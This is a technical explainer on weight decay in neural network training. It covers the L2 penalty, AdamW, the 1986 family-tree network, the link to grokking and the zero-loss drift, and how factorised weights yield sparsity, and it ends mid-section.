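# Weight decay and the interpretability of trained neural network weights

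## What is weight decay, and what makes trained weights interpretable?

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Engineers use it mainly to improve performance on data outside the training set and to keep training stable. It also has a reputation for making trained networks easier to interpret. The reasoning is that a weight can stay large under constant shrinking only if training on the task keeps restoring it, so the large weights left at the end should be the ones that matter for the task.

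People make four different claims about how weight decay affects trained weights. The first is that it makes them small. The second is that it makes them sparse, with most at or near zero, or low-rank, meaning that a weight matrix acts along only a few independent directions. The third is that it makes them discrete, clustered at a few values such as −1, 0 and 1. The fourth is that it makes them understandable to a person. Only the first comes close to following from the definition of weight decay, and whether the others hold depends on the task, the network and the training algorithm.

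A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of numbers, the weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training consists of adjusting these numbers. A loss function L condenses the network's errors on the training data into a single number. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, took half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, and described an efficient procedure, back-propagation, for computing the derivative ∂L/∂w for every weight w. This derivative, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

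w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the length of the step.

### The decay rule and the L2 penalty

Weight decay multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one in the same step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

The constant λ sets the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.002, the decay shrinks every weight by 0.2% at each step, regardless of the loss gradient.

For plain gradient descent, weight decay has exactly the same effect as adding an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. If training minimises L + (λ/2) Σw², the penalty adds λw to the gradient for each weight w. Gradient descent then updates the weight to w − η(∂L/∂w + λw), which rearranges to the same decay rule. According to the online textbook D2L, the name "weight decay" comes from the fact that, with only the penalty in the loss, the weight decays at each step. Implementations treat biases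 differently, and many don't apply the penalty to the output layer's bias.

Statisticians interpret the penalty as an assumption about the weights made before seeing any data. Suppose each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The negative logarithm of its probability density is then w²/(2s²) plus a constant. If L is likewise the negative log-probability of the data, the most probable weights minimise L + Σw²/(2s²), which is the penalised loss with λ = 1/s². Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, arrived at the same formula from data compression, where the length of a message that transmits the weights under a Gaussian code grows with the sum of their squares. A Gaussian has no spike at zero and no bumps at whole numbers, so on this reading the penalty favours only small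 weights, and if a trained network turns out sparse or discrete, something else must have contributed.

### What keeps a weight large

Training settles when the steps no longer change the weights. Setting the new w equal to the old one in the decay rule leaves

λw = −∂L/∂w

The left side is the pull toward zero, and the right side is the push from the loss. A weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps pushing it away from zero. If the loss does not depend on a weight, the right side is zero, so the weight must end at zero. The equation also implies that a network trained with decay stops a little short of the minimum of L, because every nonzero weight needs a nonzero loss gradient to balance the decay.

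A model with two weights shows both effects. Let the loss be L = ½(w₁ − 2)², which is lowest when the useful weight w₁ is 2 and does not depend on the useless weight w₂. Both weights start at 1, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. Each training step updates them by w₁ ← 0.89w₁ + 0.2 and w₂ ← 0.99w₂.

| Step | w₁, with decay | w₂, with decay | w₁, no decay | w₂, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
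| 10 | 1.563 | 0.904 | 1.651 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 1.816 | 0.605 | 1.995 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 1.818 | 0.366 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 500 | 1.818 | 0.007 | 2.000 | 1.000 |

Without decay, w₂ stays at its starting value of 1, and a person looking at the weights 2 and 1 cannot tell that the 1 is left over from initialisation. With decay, w₂ halves about every 69 steps, though it never reaches exactly zero. The useful weight, w₁, settles at 2/1.1, or about 1.818, where the pull of decay, λw₁ = 0.182, equals the remaining slope, 2 − 1.818.

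Most weights in a real network lie between these two. Let L = (h/2)(w − 2)², where h measures how sharply the loss responds to the weight. The loss alone would take every weight to 2, but with weight decay the balance is at w = 2h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.1, a weight with h = 1 settles at 1.82, one with h = 0.1 at 1, and one with h = 0.01 at 0.18.

### Decay in Adam and AdamW

Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

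m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so at step t Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives the corrected averages m̂ and v̂. The weight then moves by η m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ rescales the step of each weight by the recent size of its own gradients. Decay can enter this procedure through the gradient or through the weight itself:

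| Method | Gradient g that enters the averages | Update of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Adam | ∂L/∂w | w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | ∂L/∂w + λw | w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) |
| AdamW | ∂L/∂w | w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) |

"Plain Adam" here means Adam with neither weight decay nor an L2 penalty. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in 2019, applies decay directly to the weights. An L2 penalty instead adds λw to the gradient, which Adam then rescales. Decay and the penalty are therefore different under Adam, although they are equivalent under gradient descent.

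Values of λ from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the AdamW rule is written in two ways. The table follows the software library PyTorch, which includes the base learning rate in the decay factor. The published algorithm leaves it out, as a post on ICLR Blogposts points out, so with the common base rate of 0.001, PyTorch needs a λ a thousand times larger for the same shrinkage. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) uses PyTorch's form and gives λ = 0.1 as the usual choice for pretraining language models, which takes 0.01% off each weight per step at a learning rate of 0.001. It also says that when a model passes only once over a huge dataset, the purpose of decay shifts from generalisation towards stable optimisation. The paper does not list readable weights among the aims of decay, although they were the stated aim in 1986.

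### The family-tree network of 1986

Rumelhart and colleagues illustrated back-propagation with two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, identical in shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and has-aunt, the network had to switch on the output units for the right people. The trees contain 104 such facts, and the network trained on 100 of them. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input did not encode which people were similar. All information about the person had to pass through a layer of six units. Rumelhart and colleagues drew the weights into these six units as rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with the area showing the size.

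In the caption of that drawing, they explain that they introduced decay "to make it easier to interpret the weights", taking 0.2% off every weight after each change. After long training the decay and the error gradient balanced, so a weight's final size indicated how useful it was in reducing the error. The arithmetic supports this, because a weight that received no gradient would have nearly vanished from the drawing. Training ran for 1,500 sweeps through the data, and 0.998 to the power 1,500 is about 0.05, so such a weight would have kept 5% of its starting value. Since all weights started between −0.3 and 0.3, it would have ended within 0.015 of zero.

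The remaining weights were easy to interpret. Unit 1 mainly separated English from Italian people, and most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had similar codes. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, a companion paper on the same network, Hinton (1986) noted that no unit encoded the person's sex. He thought this was probably because the relationship term already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt, for example, is always female).

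Neither paper shows the weights of a network trained without decay, so we can't tell how much of the drawing's clarity came from decay. The training also limited weight growth in another way. A unit of this kind needs an infinitely large input to output exactly 1, so training it toward 1 makes its weights grow without bound. Any output above 0.8 was therefore counted as fully on and any below 0.2 as fully off, which removed this reason for the weights to grow, even without decay.

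Melz (1992), in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, later ran part of the missing comparison, using a faster relative of back-propagation. He withheld four facts about the Italian family. The network recovered three of them with decay but none without it, even though it learned all its training facts without decay. When one person was the answer to different questions, the internal codes for that person clustered tightly with decay and were scattered without it. Stronger decay worsened performance on both the training facts and the withheld ones. These results support the idea that decay encouraged shared structure, but the basic test had only four items, and Melz examined activity patterns rather than weights, so he did not show that the weights themselves became easier to read. He also reports that Hinton, asked about the training times in the 1986 paper, confirmed that they were probably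 wrong. Melz's own runs with Hinton's settings took around 15,000 sweeps. If the original run was longer than stated, its useless weights would have shrunk even further.

A weight's size is a limited guide to its usefulness. The balance equation relates a weight to the slope of the error at the final setting, which can differ greatly from how much the error would rise if the weight were deleted. In the two-weight example, the slope at w₁ is 0.18, yet setting w₁ to zero raises the loss from 0.017 to 2. Sizes are also comparable only between inputs on the same scale. The inputs representing people in the family trees are all zeros and ones, but an input measured in thousands needs a weight a thousand times smaller to have the same effect.

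Hinton also noted that weight decay sometimes caused two units to develop nearly the same weights, each half as large as a single unit would have needed, because (½w)² + (½w)² is less than w². Each unit then looks less important on its own than the function the two perform together.

### Three measures of size

Hinton's side effect comes from how the penalty measures size. Three such measures, called norms, recur in the theory of weight decay. The L1 norm of a weight vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. For the vector (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4.

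The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) have the same total, so both have an L1 norm of 1. Spreading the total evenly lowers the L2 norm from 1 to 0.71 and the L-infinity norm from 1 to 0.5. An L2 penalty therefore favours two half-size weights over one large weight when both options do the same job. This is unhelpful for anyone hoping to find one unit per job, and it is one reason why smallness and sparsity need separate evidence.

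### What "interpretable" can mean

Reading a drawing by eye is also a weak test. Both 1986 papers identify unit 6 as the one that represents the branch of the family. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989), a review that reprints the family-tree drawing, identifies it as unit 4 in the caption. The discrepancy may be a slip or a renumbering, but none of the three texts contains a measurement that would settle it.

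Researchers can measure the interpretability of weights in several ways. The simplest measure is the share of weights that are not close to zero. Closeness must be judged relative to the other weights, because otherwise dividing every weight by ten would make the network look sparse. For a weight matrix, researchers can use the rank, which is the number of independent directions along which the matrix acts, or in practice the number of directions that account for nearly all of its size. They can also measure how far the weights are from a short list of recognisable values, after any rescaling that leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

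Other measures concern what the network does. A circuit is a subset of weights and units that carries out an identifiable computation. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. There is less to understand when a smaller circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. The most demanding test is whether a description of a weight in words, such as "this weight raises the unit's activity when the person is Italian", correctly predicts the weight's role on data not used to write the description.

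These measures can disagree, as another network in the 1986 *Nature* paper shows. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its midpoint. The weights into one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2, and those into the other were the same with the signs reversed, to within 0.1. None of the twelve weights is near zero, so the matrix is not sparse. But its rank is practically one, because one row is the negative of the other. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 4:1:2, which is easy to recognise and has a clear purpose. Mirrored inputs have opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern sums to zero at both hidden units. The powers of two give each of the eight possible half-patterns a different sum, so only its mirror image can cancel it.

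That explanation covers all 64 possible inputs, but the network was also trained on all 64, so there is no new data to test it on. The paper lists the learning rate, the momentum and the range of starting weights for this network, but does not mention weight decay. Dense weights can thus be fully intelligible when the task has a neat solution. A network may also keep only a few hundred nonzero weights without it being clear what any of them does.

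### From readable weights to better generalisation

Within a few years, the main argument for weight decay had become that it improves generalisation. Hinton's 1989 review listed it among practical methods for doing so, and gave only one sentence to how it makes weights easier to interpret. He described the penalty as a built-in preference for models without too many strong interactions between variables, and argued that decay tends to stop a network from storing its training cases as a lookup table. In *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990) tried a different complexity penalty on sunspot numbers and currency exchange rates, and also interpreted it as an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights.

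Krogh and Hertz (1991) explained why shrinking weights should help on new data in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, and credited the observation to a 1987 paper by Hinton. They analysed a linear network whose training targets come from a "teacher" network with weights u. For each principal direction r of the training inputs, a number A measures how much the examples vary along r. With error-free targets, training with decay brings the weight along r to u_r A/(A + λ), the same formula as in the one-weight example above, with A in place of h. In directions where the examples do not vary, A and the loss gradient are both zero, so the weight would keep its starting value if decay did not shrink it exponentially towards zero. Even a tiny amount of decay therefore eventually leads to the smallest weight vector that fits the data.

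Their other result concerns errors in the targets. If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error of the learned weight along direction r is

(λ²u_r² + σ²A)/(λ + A)²

With λ = 0 this equals σ²/A, which is very large in directions that the examples barely cover. The best value is λ = σ²/u_r², the noise variance divided by the squared size of the true weight. Larger values erase signal, and smaller ones let the network fit noise.

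Krogh and Hertz tested weight decay on NetTalk, the task of learning to pronounce English text. They trained a network with about 8,400 weights on between 400 and 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. Decay with λ = 0.00008 clearly reduced the squared error on the test words. The share of wrong phonemes also fell, though proportionally less. Somewhat higher and lower values of λ gave almost the same results.

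They did not examine individual weights. They conceded that, for nonlinear networks, there is no general proof that the smallest solution is best. Their defence of it, which they called "philosophical", was that it is in a loose sense the least complex solution and the one Ockham would probably have chosen.

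## How does weight decay choose among solutions that fit the data equally well?

When a network has more weights than its training data can determine, many weight settings fit the data perfectly, and these form its zero-loss set. The loss is the same across the set, so where training ends must depend on something else. Krogh and Hertz showed that in linear networks, even a tiny amount of weight decay eventually leads to the setting with the smallest L2 norm. Two papers from 2025 extend the analysis to nonlinear networks, where training first reaches the zero-loss set almost as if there were no decay, then drifts slowly along it in the direction that lowers the norm fastest.

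### Learning addition from 1 + 1 = 2

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates both phases with a two-weight model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its single training example is x = (1, 1) with target y = 2, which represents 1 + 1 = 2. The loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is zero along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the weights (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all fit perfectly. Only the weights (1, 1) also add every other pair of numbers correctly.

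Training starts at (−1, 1) with the penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²). This penalty lacks the usual factor of ½, so each step shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Its gradient therefore changes both by the same amount, which takes them from (−1, 1) towards (0, 2) and leaves the gap between them at 2. Only decay closes the gap. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the arithmetic gives the following path, where the test error is the expected squared error on pairs of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution:

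| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 4.0000 | 4.000 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 1.969 | 0.0005 | 1.922 |
| 100 | 0.176 | 1.814 | 0.0001 | 1.340 |
| 500 | 0.628 | 1.363 | 0.0001 | 0.270 |
| 2,000 | 0.977 | 1.013 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The model fits its example within ten steps but needs well over a thousand to learn addition. This is a small-scale case of grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen data long after it has fitted its training data.

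A larger λ closes the gap between the two weights faster but leaves a higher training loss. Both weights end at 2/(2 + λ), where the loss is 4λ²/(2 + λ)². With λ = 0.01, they end at 0.995 with a loss of 0.0001, and the gap between them halves every 346 steps. With λ = 0.2, the largest value Musat tried, they end at 0.909 with a loss of 0.033, and the gap halves every 17 steps.

### Why the drift takes the steepest route

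With three weights and the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the zero-loss set is a plane, so training could lower the norm along many different paths, whereas a line allows only one. Musat ran this model from four starting points, and each time the weights went to the plane and then straight towards (1, 1, 1).

Musat proves that networks in general behave this way as the decay strength λ tends to zero, assuming squared-error loss and training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Musat also assumes that the network has at least as many weights as constraints (the number of training examples times the number of outputs), that some weight setting fits all the data, and that the output varies smoothly with the weights.

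The proof first shows that the weights stay close to the zero-loss set once they reach it. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss L + λ‖θ‖², where θ is the vector of all weights. If the weights are at θ₀ when L reaches zero, the penalised loss is then λ‖θ₀‖², so L can never rise above this value afterwards. A small enough λ therefore keeps the weights arbitrarily close to the set.

The set must also be smooth, without crossings or corners. Musat shows that this is true for almost every choice of target values. For example, if a model outputs w₁w₂ and the target is 1, the zero-loss set is a smooth hyperbola, but if the target is 0, the set consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. Musat's result applies to targets picked at random, so it doesn't guarantee smoothness for a particular set of simple targets such as zeros and ones.

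Near the set, the loss gradient is almost at right angles to it. The gradient is zero on the set itself. At a small displacement x from the nearest point of the set, the gradient is approximately Hx, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that point. Because the gradient stays zero along the set, Hv = 0 for every direction v along it, and because H is symmetric, Hx is at right angles to v. Any part of the gradient along the set must therefore come from the error in the approximation, which shrinks with the square of the distance to the set, while the whole gradient shrinks only in proportion to the distance. So the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance to the set.

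Decay pulls the weights straight towards the origin. The loss gradient cancels the part of this pull at right angles to the zero-loss set and has almost no effect on the part along it, so the weights slide along the set in the direction that reduces their distance from the origin fastest. Their speed is proportional to λ, so the drift takes a time of order 1/λ.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, reached nearly the same conclusion in work that Musat describes as concurrent. Their theorem covers both phases as λ tends to zero. Over any fixed period, the path with decay approaches the path without decay. When time is measured in units of 1/λ, the path approaches steepest descent on the norm within the set. The theorem assumes that the set is a smooth, connected collection of local minima, where the loss need not be zero, and that the weights would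 stay bounded without decay.

For linear regression, the whole path of the weights during training can be written out. The distance to the balance point shrinks as e^(−(h+λ)t) along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, but only as e^(−λt) where the loss is flat. When λ is small compared with h, the first rate is much faster, so training has two phases. The weights first settle along the curved directions, then move slowly along the flat ones.

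Real training takes finite steps. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove a version of this result for ordinary gradient descent on models that are linear in their weights. For small λ, their bound on the time needed to fit the training data does not depend on λ, but the delay before the test error falls scales as 1/λ. Their experiments with 100 examples and 1,000 weights matched both predictions. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) show that, for a broad class of nonlinear networks, gradient descent with decay enters a neighbourhood of the weight settings with the lowest training loss. Their result does not establish that the weights then drift along the steepest route.

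### Tests on nonlinear networks

Musat tested the predicted direction on addition modulo 11, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face (7 + 6 is 2). Five two-layer networks with 128 hidden units learned the task from all but seven of the possible pairs, with λ = 0.0001. Each had 2,816 weights and fewer than 800 constraints. To find the predicted direction at a given moment, Musat first trained a copy of the network for 100 steps without decay, which brought it very close to the zero-loss set. Musat then took the direction towards the origin and removed every component that would change the outputs on the training data. Finally, Musat computed the cosine similarity between this direction and the network's actual movement over ten steps, where 1 means that the two point the same way.

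The similarity was highest during grokking, which the theory attributes to the drift. But the theory predicts close agreement throughout the period after the networks fit the training data, not only a peak. Musat also does not compare the predicted direction with other directions that lower the norm, such as straight towards the origin. The result therefore supports the general picture more than the specific claim about the steepest route.

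A simulation gives stronger evidence that lowering the norm is enough to produce grokking. Musat assumed that the second layer adjusts instantly, so that it is always the smallest one that fits the training data. The first-layer weights W₁ then follow the gradient of

λ‖W₁‖² + λ Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)

Here the matrix H holds the hidden units' outputs on the training examples, and Y holds the targets. The second term is λ times the squared norm of that smallest second layer. There is no error term because the training loss is exactly zero throughout. In five simulated runs on addition modulo 37, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps but became perfect after about 2,000. The first layer also developed the circular arrangement of numbers that trained networks use for this task.

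Boursier and colleagues observed the same sequence in ordinary training on other problems. In one experiment, a model had to reconstruct a 20 × 20 table of rank 3 from about half of its entries. With λ = 0.001, it fitted the visible entries by about time 1 (the number of steps times the step size), but its predictions for the hidden entries were still poor. By about time 10,000, it had drifted to the correct table. They also trained a network of 100 ReLU units on ten points from a simple curve. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. This network also fitted the points early, but it approximated the curve well only much later, as its norm fell. The theorem does not strictly apply to this network because ReLU units are not smooth.

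### Does the smallest norm give whole numbers?

Weight decay does not favor whole numbers, although the answer (1, 1) in the addition example might suggest that it does. That answer is appealing because it is the rule a person would write down, but training the same model on 1 + 2 = 3 does not produce whole-number weights.

The zero-loss set is now the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 3. The point (1, 1) is still on it, but the point with the smallest L2 norm is (0.6, 1.2). For a single example, the smallest-L2 solution is always a multiple of the input vector, because any component at right angles to the input adds to the norm without changing the output. Here it is 3/5 of (1, 2). A model with these weights gives 1.8 as the answer to 1 + 1. Other norms select other points on the line:

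| Norm to minimise | Weights | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| L2 | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.8 | 1.34 | 1.2 |
| L-infinity | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.0 |

The second input is twice as large as the first, so a unit of weight has twice the effect there. Minimising the L1 norm therefore puts all the weight on that input. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest weight, so minimising it raises both weights together until the output reaches the target. The weights are then equal but not necessarily whole numbers. With a target of 4, both would be 4/3.

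*Democratic Representations* (Studer, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014) shows the same contrast in a system of 64 equations with 128 unknowns. Most entries of the solution with the smallest L-infinity norm had the same absolute value. The solution with the smallest L1 norm was sparse, and the one with the smallest L2 norm had neither property. An optimiser can also favour one of these norms without any penalty. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that changing the optimisation algorithm can change which solution is reached.

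In the 1 + 1 = 2 example, the weights are equal because the data are symmetric. Swapping the two inputs leaves the training example unchanged, so swapping the two weights changes neither the loss nor the norm. Only one point on the line has the smallest L2 norm, so the swap must leave that point where it is, which means its two weights are equal. They equal 1 because the target is 2. If the target were 3, both would be 1.5.

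The solution that weight decay favors also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the second input in 1 + 2 = 3 is recorded in units twice as large, so the example becomes x = (1, 1) with target 3. The smallest-L2 weights are then 1.5 and 1.5. Converted back to the old units, the second weight is 0.75 instead of 1.2, so the model has learned a different rule from the same example. Adding 2 + 1 = 3 to the training data would remove the ambiguity, because only the weights (1, 1) fit both examples in the original units.

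The values that training reaches therefore depend on the norm and on the data, including their symmetries. Whether they generalise depends on whether the right answer is small in the norm that training minimises. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found the same two phases with other penalties, again with a delay inversely proportional to the penalty strength. On the task of recovering a sparse vector from a limited number of measurements, an L1 penalty succeeded after a delay. An L2 penalty alone failed whatever the size of the starting weights, although it did cause a sudden change in the test error. In a network trained on addition modulo 97 with an L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose although the network generalised.

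### Strong decay, noise and imperfect fits

The theorems describe the limit of very small λ. In the 1 + 1 = 2 example, raising λ to 2 reduces both weights to 0.5, so the model outputs 1 instead of 2. Models with several layers can fail more abruptly. Suppose a model outputs w₁w₂, the target is 1 and the penalty is λ(w₁² + w₂²). The penalised loss is lowest when each squared weight equals 1 − λ, for λ up to 1, and when both weights are exactly zero for any larger λ.

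Weight decay can change how training proceeds even when it is too weak to worsen the fit. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) reports that the curvature of the loss around the weights behaves very differently once decay exceeds a critical strength. Training often uses decay above this strength, and doing so does not harm the test loss. Some ordinary training that works well may therefore lie outside the small-decay limit.

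Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data, and the resulting noise can also push the weights along the zero-loss set. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) analyses training with random errors added to the labels. Training again has two phases, but the second lowers a different quantity from the weight norm. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) describes this quantity as the sharpness of the loss, the sum of its curvatures in all directions. When training includes both weight decay and noise, they can push the weights towards different solutions, and their relative strength should determine which effect dominates.

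If the training targets contain permanent errors, every zero-loss solution reproduces them, and weight decay can only select the one with the smallest weights. Krogh and Hertz's formula already implied that the best λ is not close to zero when the targets are noisy. Xu and colleagues leave this case open and note that, with their methods, arbitrarily small decay may prevent generalisation entirely.

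The drift may also stop before it reaches the smallest norm. On a curved zero-loss set, it starts where the first phase ended and moves in the direction that reduces the norm. Boursier and colleagues prove only that it ends at a point where no small movement along the set lowers the norm to first order. Suppose the zero-loss set of a two-weight model is the oval w₁²/9 + (w₂ − 0.2)² = 1. Its closest point to the origin is (0, −0.8), but (0, 1.2) is also closer to the origin than the points near it on the oval. Training that arrives near the top of the oval ends at (0, 1.2). The starting weights therefore still influence the result, however long training lasts.

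Even a network with a suitable norm may fail to generalise. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, studied small transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each part of the input contributes. They constructed networks with matching norms, some of which failed to generalise because their attention gave too little weight to the relevant parts of the input.

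Many networks never reach a zero-loss set. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the network gives to the correct answer. This loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so no finite weights form a zero-loss set for decay to move the network along. Musat's analysis does not cover cross-entropy, and Boursier and colleagues leave classification to future work. A language model that passes only once over a huge dataset does not fit it perfectly either, so decay acts against the loss gradient throughout training instead of becoming the main influence on the weights once the data have been fitted.

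## Why can shrinking all weights leave a network sparse or low-rank?

On a single layer, weight decay tends to spread weight out and leaves few exact zeros. In networks with several layers, it can switch off whole units or remove whole directions from a weight matrix. This happens because the output of a layered network depends on products of weights, and an L2 penalty on the factors of a product acts as a different penalty on the product itself.

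### Why decay rarely removes a single weight

Weight decay pulls a weight toward zero with strength λw, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks. At w = 0.01 the pull is a hundredth as strong as at w = 1, and even a weak push from the loss can hold the weight there. An L1 penalty, λ|w|, pulls with strength λ however small the weight is.

The one-weight model with loss (h/2)(w − 2)² shows the difference. As before, the L2 penalty leaves the weight at 2h/(h + λ). The L1 penalty leaves it at 2 − λ/h, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.1, the results are:

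| Sensitivity of the loss, h | Final weight, L2 penalty | Final weight, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0 |

The L1 penalty removes weights that hardly affect the loss. Statisticians call linear regression with this penalty the lasso and use it to select a few relevant inputs from many.

### A product of two weights

Suppose that w is the product uv of two numbers, and that training applies decay to both. The output depends only on the product, so a network can represent w = 4 as 8 × ½, 4 × 1 or 2 × 2. The penalty (u² + v²)/2 is about 32.1 for the first pair, 8.5 for the second and 4 for the third. No pair costs less than 4, because

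(u² + v²)/2 = |uv| + (|u| − |v|)²/2

and the last term is zero only when the factors have the same size. The cheapest way to make w therefore costs |w|, which is an L1 penalty.

The effect of weight decay on each factor still weakens as the factor shrinks, but now the effect of the loss weakens too. By the chain rule, the loss gradient for u is L′(w)v, where L′(w) is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. If u and v are equal and positive, both change at the rate −(L′(w) + λ)u. When the slope at w = 0 is smaller in magnitude than λ, decay outweighs the loss however small the factors get, and they shrink exponentially towards zero. In the example with h = 0.01, the slope at zero has magnitude 0.02 and λ is 0.1, so the weight that settled at 0.18 as a single number would shrink to zero as a product.

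This argument holds only if the factors have equal sizes, which decay brings about. Under gradient flow, the loss alone changes u² and v² at the same rate, so any initial difference between them remains. Adding decay shrinks that difference as e^(−2λt).

The same change of penalty alters the solution of the 1 + 2 = 3 example. A small L2 penalty on the two weights selects (0.6, 1.2). If each weight is instead a product of two decayed numbers, the penalty selects the L1 solution, (0, 1.5), which ignores the first input. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general result that a linear model whose coefficients are all such products, trained with squared error and L2 decay, is equivalent to the lasso. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Yves Grandvalet on linear models.

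### More than two factors

With D factors, the sum of their squares is smallest when all have the size |w|^(1/D), and it then equals D|w|^(2/D). For example, the cheapest way to make 8 from three factors is 2 × 2 × 2, with a sum of squares of 12. Dropping the constant D, the table compares the cost of putting a total weight of 1 in one place with the cost of splitting it evenly between two:

| Factors per weight | Cost of (1, 0) | Cost of (½, ½) |
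|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.41 |

Ordinary L2 decay on single weights gives a smaller penalty when a fixed total is spread over several weights than when it is concentrated in one. If each weight is a product of two factors and decay applies to the factors, the two penalties are equal, so the outcome depends on the data. With three or more factors, the penalty is smaller when the total is concentrated.

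Engineers can use this effect deliberately. Gradient descent handles a direct L1 penalty poorly at zero, where the penalty has a corner, so Ziyin and Wang applied the two-factor version to general neural networks in *spred* (2022). In *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025), Kolb, Weber and colleagues extended the method to more factors. They replaced every weight with a product of D factors, trained the factors by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, and multiplied them out at the end. They proved that the factorized problem has the same minima as the original network with the penalty |w|^(2/D).

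One experiment on the image dataset CIFAR-10 tested how far different methods could shrink a ResNet-18 network while keeping its accuracy within ten percentage points of the full network. Using two factors per weight cut the number of nonzero weights 1,169-fold, and using three cut it 1,456-fold. The pruning methods tested, which delete weights by a separate criterion, achieved at most a 721-fold reduction.

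Where training ends can depend on the learning rate as well as on the minimum of the penalised loss. In one experiment with four factors, a network trained with a large learning rate was 99.4% sparse, while one trained with a small learning rate was not sparse but generalised equally well.

Using three or more factors can also leave useful weights stuck at zero. When all D factors have size u, the push from the loss on each is proportional to u^(D−1), while the pull of decay is proportional to u. If D is at least three, the push shrinks faster than the pull as u approaches zero, so a weight that comes close enough to zero cannot grow back. Kolb and colleagues had to design a special initialisation to keep weights from starting too close to zero to learn, and they found no further gain in sparsity beyond four factors.

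The effect also depends on the optimiser. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) reports that AdamW's decoupled decay balances the factors differently from gradient flow and requires more factors to produce sparsity.

### How decay switches off whole neurons

Ordinary networks contain products without any such redesign, because a signal passing through a unit is multiplied by the unit's incoming weights and then by its outgoing weights. Parhi and Nowak (2023) explain in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 5 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 5 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

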